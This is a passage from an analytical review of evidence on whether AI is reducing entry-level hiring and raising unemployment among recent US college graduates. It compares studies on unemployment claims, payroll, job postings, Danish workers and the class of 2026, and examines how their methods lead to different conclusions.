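For workers in general, they divided the number of people claiming unemployment insurance in each broad occupation and state by the number employed there. This "unemployment risk" is usually 20% to 80% lower in occupations exposed to AI than in unexposed ones such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. Risk in the most exposed occupations then levelled off, whereas it should have kept rising if AI were the cause.

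The shrinking advantage followed the Federal Reserve's policy rate closely. In a model without interest rates, AI exposure seems to have a large effect after ChatGPT's launch. Once Frank and colleagues let the effect of interest rates vary with exposure, the launch explained almost nothing more. This result is a serious problem for any study that uses November 2022 as the starting date and ignores monetary policy. It is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause, because rates rose sharply only once during the period, and AI spread during the same years. Early 2022 was also a post-pandemic trough, so some of the increase was a return to normal.

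Insurance claims miss most of the people Levanon is concerned with, because a graduate who has never held a steady job usually can't claim. They would also miss a fall in hiring that involves no layoffs, which is what the payroll data show. Frank and colleagues therefore turned to more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and asked whether each graduating class got its share of exposed jobs:

gap = 100 × (class's share of exposed first jobs − class's share of all first jobs) / class's share of all first jobs

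If the class of 2022 started 20% of all first jobs in a month but only 18% of those most exposed to AI, its gap would be −10%. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse than those of 2013 to 2020 both before and after ChatGPT's launch, with no sharp change at the launch. They also did worse in the best-paid jobs, regardless of exposure to AI. This is good evidence that the trouble started without ChatGPT and extended beyond AI-exposed work, but it doesn't rule out that AI contributed later. The data on job starts end in December 2024, and the profiles leave out anyone who found no job within three years.

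When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs started within 12 months, the class of 2023 still found exposed jobs faster than other jobs, as earlier classes had. Without that limit, graduates of 2023 and 2024 who entered exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, but the data followed these two classes for a shorter time than earlier ones.

Their last test used 3 million course syllabi to estimate how far each graduate's coursework covered tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's launch, graduates with more exposed coursework had higher pay in their first jobs and shorter job searches. The effects are tiny, at 0.007 and 0.019 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of exposed coursework. In a job one standard deviation more exposed than average, such coursework was associated with pay 0.020 standard deviations lower before the launch and 0.005 lower afterwards.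 The abstract mentions higher pay for these graduates in highly exposed jobs, but these coefficients show only a smaller pay penalty.

Another result from the same regressions gives Levanon more support. The pay advantage of entering a more exposed occupation shrank by about 70% after the launch, which either AI or the slump in tech could explain. The pay figures are also estimates, which the data firm Revelio Labs based on job title, employer, location and other details, and the syllabi end in 2017. Graduates chose their own courses, so those with more exposed coursework may have been stronger candidates. In any case, the expertise upheaval concerns only the simplest coding and analysis, and a graduate with better training may move past that stage sooner.

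Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet reached a similar view in January 2026 in the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, which called the AI diagnosis "flawed". Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations were already losing ground, but attribute the loss to a pandemic boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and was back at its earlier level by November 2022. If the boom were the only cause, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points, including during a period when interest rates were falling.

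Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal (2026) offer a likely compromise in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from SIEPR, another Stanford institute. They point out that after Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls, the decline for young workers was not notable until 2024. Other forces may well have started the slump, with AI contributing later, when the tools were better and more firms had them.

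### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

In *AI and Jobs*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) looked for AI's effect in the Current Population Survey. Their main exposure score is built the same way as the one in Levanon's 2024 report with SHRM. From 2022 to early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. Among young workers and recent graduates, it rose gradually whether or not their occupations were exposed. Four other exposure scores gave broadly similar results, though two of them showed unemployment rising by an extra 0.2 or 0.3 points among the most exposed workers.

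The difference has since almost disappeared. When SIEPR extended the series into 2026, the increases in unemployment since 2022 were 0.77 points for the most exposed workers and 0.85 for the least exposed. The two sets of figures imply that after early 2025, unemployment rose by nearly half a point among the most exposed and fell slightly among the least exposed. The 2025 numbers are therefore a poor guide to the present, though the change still isn't evidence of mass job losses.

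The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, which is a more serious problem for new graduates. A graduate who waited tables during college and can't find work as an analyst counts as an unemployed waiter, so a hiring freeze for analysts would raise unemployment in a *less* exposed occupation. Eckhardt and Goldschlag note that fewer than 1% of workers aged 22 to 27 have never had a job, but a graduate whose last job was in a restaurant is still counted in the wrong occupation.

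Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, avoided the problem by counting employed workers. The number of workers under 30 grew by roughly 19% less in the most exposed quarter of occupations than in the least exposed, but unemployment among young workers in the exposed jobs was not higher. Fewer young people were entering these occupations. The same kind of survey can therefore support either side, depending on whether researchers count people without jobs or people with them.

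The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, asked whether AI had changed the mix of occupations unusually fast. A common measure of this is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore an earlier mix. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* series, the Yale researchers found only a slight increase in the pace of change and no decline in employment in highly exposed occupations. They also found that the jobs of young graduates had not diverged from those of older ones. These findings are evidence against a rapid upheaval across the workforce. But the mix includes only people with jobs, so it leaves out unemployed graduates, and it doesn't change if firms replace beginners with experienced people in the same occupation.

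Raderman, writing for the policy group Employ America, looked at the employment of graduates aged 22 to 27 by industry. Since November 2022, their employment in industries where more than 10% of firms use AI had kept pace with their employment elsewhere, after falling behind over the previous four years. This counts against Levanon's view, because it covers the young graduates his argument is about. But the industries that use AI include education, where graduates' employment grew, as well as information and professional services, where it fell. Raderman also found no link between a college major's AI exposure and the change in its unemployment rate, but the data on majors ended in 2023, when too few firms used AI for this to be much of a test.

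### Denmark

Danish records link each worker to an employer, so economists can base comparisons on actual use of AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 AI-exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024. Using difference-in-differences, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch, even though most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots. According to an updated abstract, this also holds for early-career jobs.

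The Danish results are the strongest evidence against a quick effect on people who already have jobs. Data on hours at each workplace should also show whether firms that used AI hired fewer people. But the comparison would miss a fall in hiring at all firms, including those that had not adopted AI. That is the pattern to expect if Levanon is right that employers are holding back because they expect automation. The results also stop at about the point where the controlled Stanford estimates begin to show a decline, and Danish employers may have behaved differently from American ones.

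Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) compared US firms that advertised for generative-AI specialists, which they treated as adopters, with firms that didn't. They found that junior employment fell at the adopters from 2023. Frank and colleagues object that junior employment had already stopped keeping up with senior employment in mid-2022.

### Slow hiring and young people without degrees

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies workers' pay and jobs, blames the weak hiring of young graduates on a general lack of hiring. In the year to March 2026, US employers' monthly hires averaged 3.3% of employment, down from 4.1% three years earlier and about the same as in 2013 and 2014. Hiring fell less in the industries that employ many young graduates than in the economy as a whole, and fell most in leisure and hospitality. The information sector lost 8.5% of its jobs after 2023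 but employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

AI can't be the main cause of a hiring freeze this wide, because the freeze includes hotels, which have few tasks a chatbot could take over. But industry totals include workers of every age and occupation, so they can't show whether banks cut junior analysts more than other staff.

The Economic Policy Institute also compared young people aged 22 to 27 with and without a four-year degree. On its exposure scale, where the average occupation scores zero, graduates' jobs scored 1.00 and non-graduates' jobs −0.61. Yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years. The rise among non-graduates seems to contradict the July 2025 report, in which unemployment was stable among less educated young people.

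Both findings can be right. The July 2025 report starts from 2018–19, while the Economic Policy Institute starts from about 2023, soon after the staff shortages of 2022. If unemployment among less educated young people fell during those shortages and then returned to its earlier level, it would show no change since 2018–19 but a rise since 2023. The report also averages the two years to June 2025, while the Economic Policy Institute's latest figures run to March 2026.

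The age bands widen the difference. The report uses ages 20 to 24, but few people have a bachelor's degree at 20 or 21, so its graduates are mostly 22 to 24 while its comparison group includes many younger workers. The Economic Policy Institute's age band avoids this mismatch but includes graduates who have been working for several years.

### Which disagreements are about facts

| Study | Population | Outcome | Comparison group |
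|---|---|---|---|
| Levanon and colleagues | Graduates aged 20–24 | Unemployment | Less educated people of the same age |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time employees aged 22–25 | Number employed | Same age, less exposed jobs |
| Frank and colleagues, claims | Insured workers of all ages | Unemployment claims | Less exposed occupations |
| Frank and colleagues, profiles | Graduates who found a job | Share of exposed first jobs | Classes of 2013–2020 |
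| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Mainly workers of all ages | Unemployment | Less exposed occupations |
| Yale Budget Lab | Employed people | Mix of occupations | Earlier periods; older graduates |
| Raderman | Graduates aged 22–27 | Employment by industry | Industries that use less AI |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers in exposed jobs | Earnings and hours | Workers and workplaces without AI adoption |
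| Economic Policy Institute | Graduates aged 22–27 | Unemployment | Same age, no four-year degree |

Much of the apparent disagreement with Levanon arises because the studies cover different populations. The main results of Eckhardt and Goldschlag, the Yale Budget Lab and the Danish study concern people who mostly already have jobs. These results refute a claim of widespread displacement, but Levanon's claim is about people trying to enter the workforce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread displacement, in the same data that show the gap for young workers.

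The findings on layoffs are harder to reconcile. The July 2025 report found that layoff rates for young graduates had nearly doubled since before the pandemic, while the payroll data show separations of young workers falling since 2022. The different starting dates again explain part of the gap. Separations also include quits, which have dropped enough to hide a rise in layoffs. But separations fell at least as much in jobs exposed to AI as in other jobs, which would be odd if layoffs had doubled in the exposed jobs.

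According to the report, employers cut entry-level postings while senior postings held steady. Frank and colleagues cite New York Fed research showing that junior and senior postings fell at similar rates in occupations highly exposed to AI. Both findings can't be true of the same jobs over the same period, and the expertise upheaval argument depends on the report's finding.

The change could be structural even if AI did not cause it. The Economic Policy Institute expects the market to be hard for graduates to enter while hiring is low, but expects no lasting change in the kinds of work available to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour structural causes over the business cycle because the payroll gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked. The causes they suggest include remote work and disrupted schooling as well as AI, so Levanon could be right that the old entry-level market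 won't return but wrong about how much AI contributed.

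## Levanon's later statements and the data of 2026

In an interview with BambooHR, a maker of personnel software, after the July 2025 report, Levanon reduced the report's four drivers to two main causes, AI and the surplus of graduates. He said employers' reluctance to train people after the Great Resignation could be "an overreaction" and mattered less than these long-term forces. He expected "a prolonged period of weakness" in office jobs, though milder than the decline of manufacturing in the Midwest because it would be less concentrated in particular regions.

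He also thought employers would demand more education instead of bringing junior jobs back. An aspiring economist can now start as a research assistant or go to graduate school first, and if research assistant jobs disappear, more people will choose graduate school. The extra schooling may help individuals, but it doesn't shrink the surplus of degree holders. The unusually low quit rates that Levanon and de Zeeuw found among workers with PhDs suggest that demand for workers with advanced degrees was already weak.

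In a 2026 episode of the Career Education Report, a podcast from an association of career colleges, Levanon put the "glut" of graduates first among the causes of weak hiring and said AI was "contributing". He pointed to falling entry-level postings and warned that graduates could soon face recession-like conditions, but added, "I wouldn't say we are in a crisis situation yet." By his count, unemployment among young graduates was higher than in 70% of months this century.

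In his slides for the *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness* (Levanon, 2026), Levanon wrote that "AI is starting to eliminate office jobs", whereas in 2024 he had written that it "will". He also attributed part of the growth in productivity to AI, a contribution he had thought in 2024 that nobody could yet quantify. He has therefore become more confident that AI is already replacing office work, but his explanation of the graduate slump has changed less. He still considers AI one of two main causes, and he has not estimated how much of the rise in unemployment it accounts for.

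### Cutting hiring before AI can do the work

Levanon's argument that employers are holding back because they expect automation depends on how long a beginner takes to pay off. Suppose a graduate costs an accounting firm $40,000 more than the work is worth during two years of training. The graduate then brings in $20,000 a year more than they cost, for four years. If there is a probability *p* that AI takes over the job just as the training ends, the firm's expected gain from hiring is:

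(1 − *p*) × $80,000 − $40,000

Hiring a graduate is profitable only if *p* is below one half. A firm that puts *p* at 60% expects to lose $8,000 on each graduate, so it stops hiring them, even if it has never bought an AI tool. An experienced accountant is useful from the first month, so the same forecast gives the firm much less reason not to hire one.

Low AI use therefore doesn't refute Levanon. Employ America stresses how few firms used AI in 2023, and Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that companies "had barely begun to deploy" AI when the graduate gap emerged. Both points are strong objections to the idea that AI had already replaced junior staff, but they are little evidence against the idea that firms were planning for it to do so.

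The argument works only from late 2022, however, because few employers were planning around chatbots before ChatGPT. According to Iscenko and Millet, job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. They see the later drop in young workers' employment as a delayed result of that fall. If firms stop recruiting, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 shrinks quickly, while older groups still gain members as younger colleagues age into them. This delay could explain a fall in 2023, but it is a less convincing explanation for a gap that was still widening in 2026.

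A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, finds that early-career hiring in industries exposed to AI fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Firms had barely had time to replace anyone, so the timing is more consistent with firms acting on expectations about AI than with their actual use of it. The timing is also consistent with any other cause that arose in the same months, and one of the paper's methods shows some trends shifting as early as the start of the pandemic.

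A better test would compare firms that use AI equally little but disagree about how soon it will do junior work. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) has some of the necessary data, with résumés covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms and a way of identifying the firms that adopted AI. Junior employment dropped at adopters, which seems to favour actual use as the explanation, but adopters are probably also the firms that expect most from AI, so the comparison can't separate use from expectations. Researchers would also need to know what each employer expects. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work has surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders about entry-level hiring, and researchers could link answers like these to each firm's later payroll.

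Cuts based on a forecast could also end quickly if the forecast changes, which fits poorly with Levanon's view that the slump is structural. Kellogg Insight, a business-school magazine, reports that IBM plans to substantially increase entry-level hiring, and that the accounting firm PwC, after partly cutting back such hiring, has recommitted to it in about 20% of its offices. These announcements from a few large companies don't show that hiring has recovered.

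### More output from fewer office workers

Early in 2026, Levanon argued in *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core* that white-collar industries had undergone a structural change that hardly depends on AI. He looked at finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which together produce more than 40% of US output. Before 2022, these industries added workers whenever they grew, except in recessions. Since then, their output has kept rising while their employment has slipped. Because these industries give many graduates their first job, he argued, hiring may not "snap back" when the economy grows.

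Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that these white-collar industries added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, then lost an average of 191,000 a year in the three years after their employment peaked in November 2022. Employment in the rest of the private sector grew by 4.1% after that peak. Had the 2010–2019 pattern continued, the white-collar industries would employ 2.3 million more people. That figure is probably too high, because the baseline starts just after a deep recession, when firms had unusually many jobs to refill.

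Overhiring could produce the same pattern. A firm with too many employees in 2022 would have had low output per worker, which would rise as the firm cut staff. Levanon's six-year comparison partly answers this, because it starts before the pandemic and still shows productivity in these industries growing faster than it used to. He called AI a "plausible contributor" whose role the data could not isolate. According to Axios, firms first corrected their overhiring, then streamlined their work, and only in 2025 and 2026 saw or anticipated savings from AI. If so, AI cannot have started the slump, but it may be prolonging it.

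Levanon expects the worst losses to come later. *Technology Moves Gradually. Job Losses Often Don't*, a May 2026 post in his newsletter Labor Matters, points out that most of the roughly 7 million US manufacturing jobs lost between 1979 and 2010 went during recessions or soon after them. Office support jobs followed a similar path, with more than 2 million lost around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Firms could have automated earlier, but a recession made it urgent and gave them an excuse. If AI follows this pattern, we can infer little about its eventual effect from a quiet labour market in 2026. Levanon's distinction between structural and cyclical causes would also be very hard to apply, because the next recession would bring both kinds of job loss at once.

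### Clerical jobs and the trouble with exposure scores

In August 2026, Levanon published an analysis of which occupations had shrunk. He used a federal survey of about 1.1 million workplaces and compared 2015–2019 with 2023–2025. He measured each occupation's growth relative to the average for the industries that employ it, so that bank clerks would not appear to be declining just because banks were cutting staff.

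| Occupation | Growth per year, 2015–19 | Growth per year, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 3.2% | −4.2% |
| Human resources specialists | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Lawyers | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Engineers | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| Operations managers | 4.7% | 5.5% |

Levanon's explanation is that AI and other software replace work that an employer can fully specify and check, but not work that depends on judgement and responsibility. Within computing, the number of programmers who write code to someone else's design fell, while the number of software developers grew by about 2% a year and the number of data scientists by about 17%.

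The result contradicts the usual AI exposure scores. A good predictor of job losses should have a clearly negative correlation with employment growth, but across 29 groups of white-collar occupations, one well-known score had a correlation of +0.28 and another +0.05. These estimates are imprecise because there are so few groups. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about −0.10 to 0.59 for the first and −0.32 to 0.41 for the second, so a weak negative relationship remains possible. The first score works much like the one Levanon built for SHRM in 2024, so his criticism also applies to his own earlier work.

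Levanon concludes that a study that finds no link between exposure and employment may have found none because its exposure score is bad. This would weaken several of the findings against him, including Eckhardt and Goldschlag's. But the Stanford payroll study, the best evidence on his side, uses the second of these scores. If the score can't predict which jobs shrink, he needs to explain why it predicts so well which jobs lost workers aged 22 to 25. Perhaps it works for beginners, whose jobs consist mostly of tasks, but not for their managers.

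The analysis covers workers of all ages, so it can't show what happened to new graduates. Most clerical jobs don't require a degree, so their decline hurts graduates mainly by removing fallback jobs. The professional occupations that graduates train for have largely grown. The July 2025 report can still be right if firms filled those professional jobs with experienced people. Yet in August 2026 Levanon predicted that the pressure would reach junior analysts and paralegals, even though, according to his 2025 report, the entry-level share of data analysis postings had already fallen steeply by 2024. Postings fall before employment does, but two years is a long delay for jobs that people usually leave quickly.

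Several of the declines began before generative AI, so Levanon calls it an "accelerant" of older automation and considers "AI specifically" harder to support as a cause than "technology broadly". One reader commented that firms had also hired too many customer service and office staff between 2020 and 2022. Levanon's adjustment for industry wouldn't correct for this, since the overhiring would be specific to those occupations. Other critics doubt that job totals can settle the question. In *Enabling Technologies Don't Show Up in Aggregate Job Numbers*, a reply to an article by Levanon, dblong wrote that forty years of data on knowledge workers show no dip for the internet or any other enabling technology. Levanon agrees that new jobs hide lost ones in the totals, and estimates that AI has created hundreds of thousands of jobs.

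His forecasts are specific enough to be proven wrong. He expects employment of claims adjusters, cost estimators, and compensation and benefits specialists to start falling within two to three years. In the current data, employment in all three occupations is growing or roughly flat.

### The class of 2026

In June 2026, the New York Fed's unemployment rate was 5.7% for recent graduates aged 22 to 27 and 4.1% for all workers. The gap of 1.6 points was the same as in March 2025, before the Institute published its report, but twice the gap in June 2025. As Levanon predicted, the market for graduates had not recovered, but whether it had worsened depends on the starting month. Underemployment rose more steadily. CareerForce, a Minnesota state employment service, reports that the New York Fed's underemployment rate rose from 41.2% in March to 42.5% in the fourth quarter of 2025, the highest since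 2020.

Many people expected a worse job market for the class of 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who co-wrote the payroll study, said in an article on Ohio State University's website (2026) that, if trends held, AI's impact would be "quite a bit more noticeable" by spring. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that graduate unemployment might be the highest in years.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested these fears with CPS data through August. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree as their highest degree and were no longer in school. This group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They then used difference-in-differences to test whether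 recent graduates had fared worse than older graduates or young people without a degree.

Fairlie and Wu found no spike in the summer of 2026 and no statistically significant rise relative to either comparison group. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that AI suddenly shut out the class of 2026, but it is much weaker evidence against Levanon's account of the years before. If AI had already reduced hiring by 2024 or 2025, those bad summers are part of the baseline, and an equally bad summer in 2026 would show no change. The CPS also samples few people in such a narrow group each month, so it could miss a modest rise. And a graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, which matters when underemployment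 is rising.

Fairlie and Wu also asked whether an occupation's unemployment in 2026 was related to its AI exposure or to how easily people can do the work from home. They report some evidence of a link with remote work. Such a link is plausible, since *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Emanuel and colleagues in which remote work made junior staff more costly to train. But remote work became common in 2020, so it is not obvious why it should raise unemployment more in 2026 than in the summers just before. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly computer work, so the link may partly reflect AI or a slump in office hiring.

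The Yale Budget Lab again found no clear link between AI use and employment in its 14 October analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Are entry-level postings still falling?

On the podcast, Levanon said that employers who cut hiring mostly cut positions for new entrants. The Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg article on a fall of roughly 37% in New York's entry-level postings between 2022 and 2024. Wilkins's *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (September 2026) described a "bloodbath" in the city's entry-level postings for computer science graduates.

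Neither decline is enough to support Levanon's claim or Wilkins's headline, because almost any count of postings that starts during the staff shortages of 2022 will fall. If senior postings also dropped by 37%, beginners suffered from a general slump rather than a change in whom employers wanted. For Levanon's claim to hold, the entry-level *share* of postings must have fallen, but Indeed's 2026 analysis found it largely stable. The share could still have fallen in a few fields such as software.
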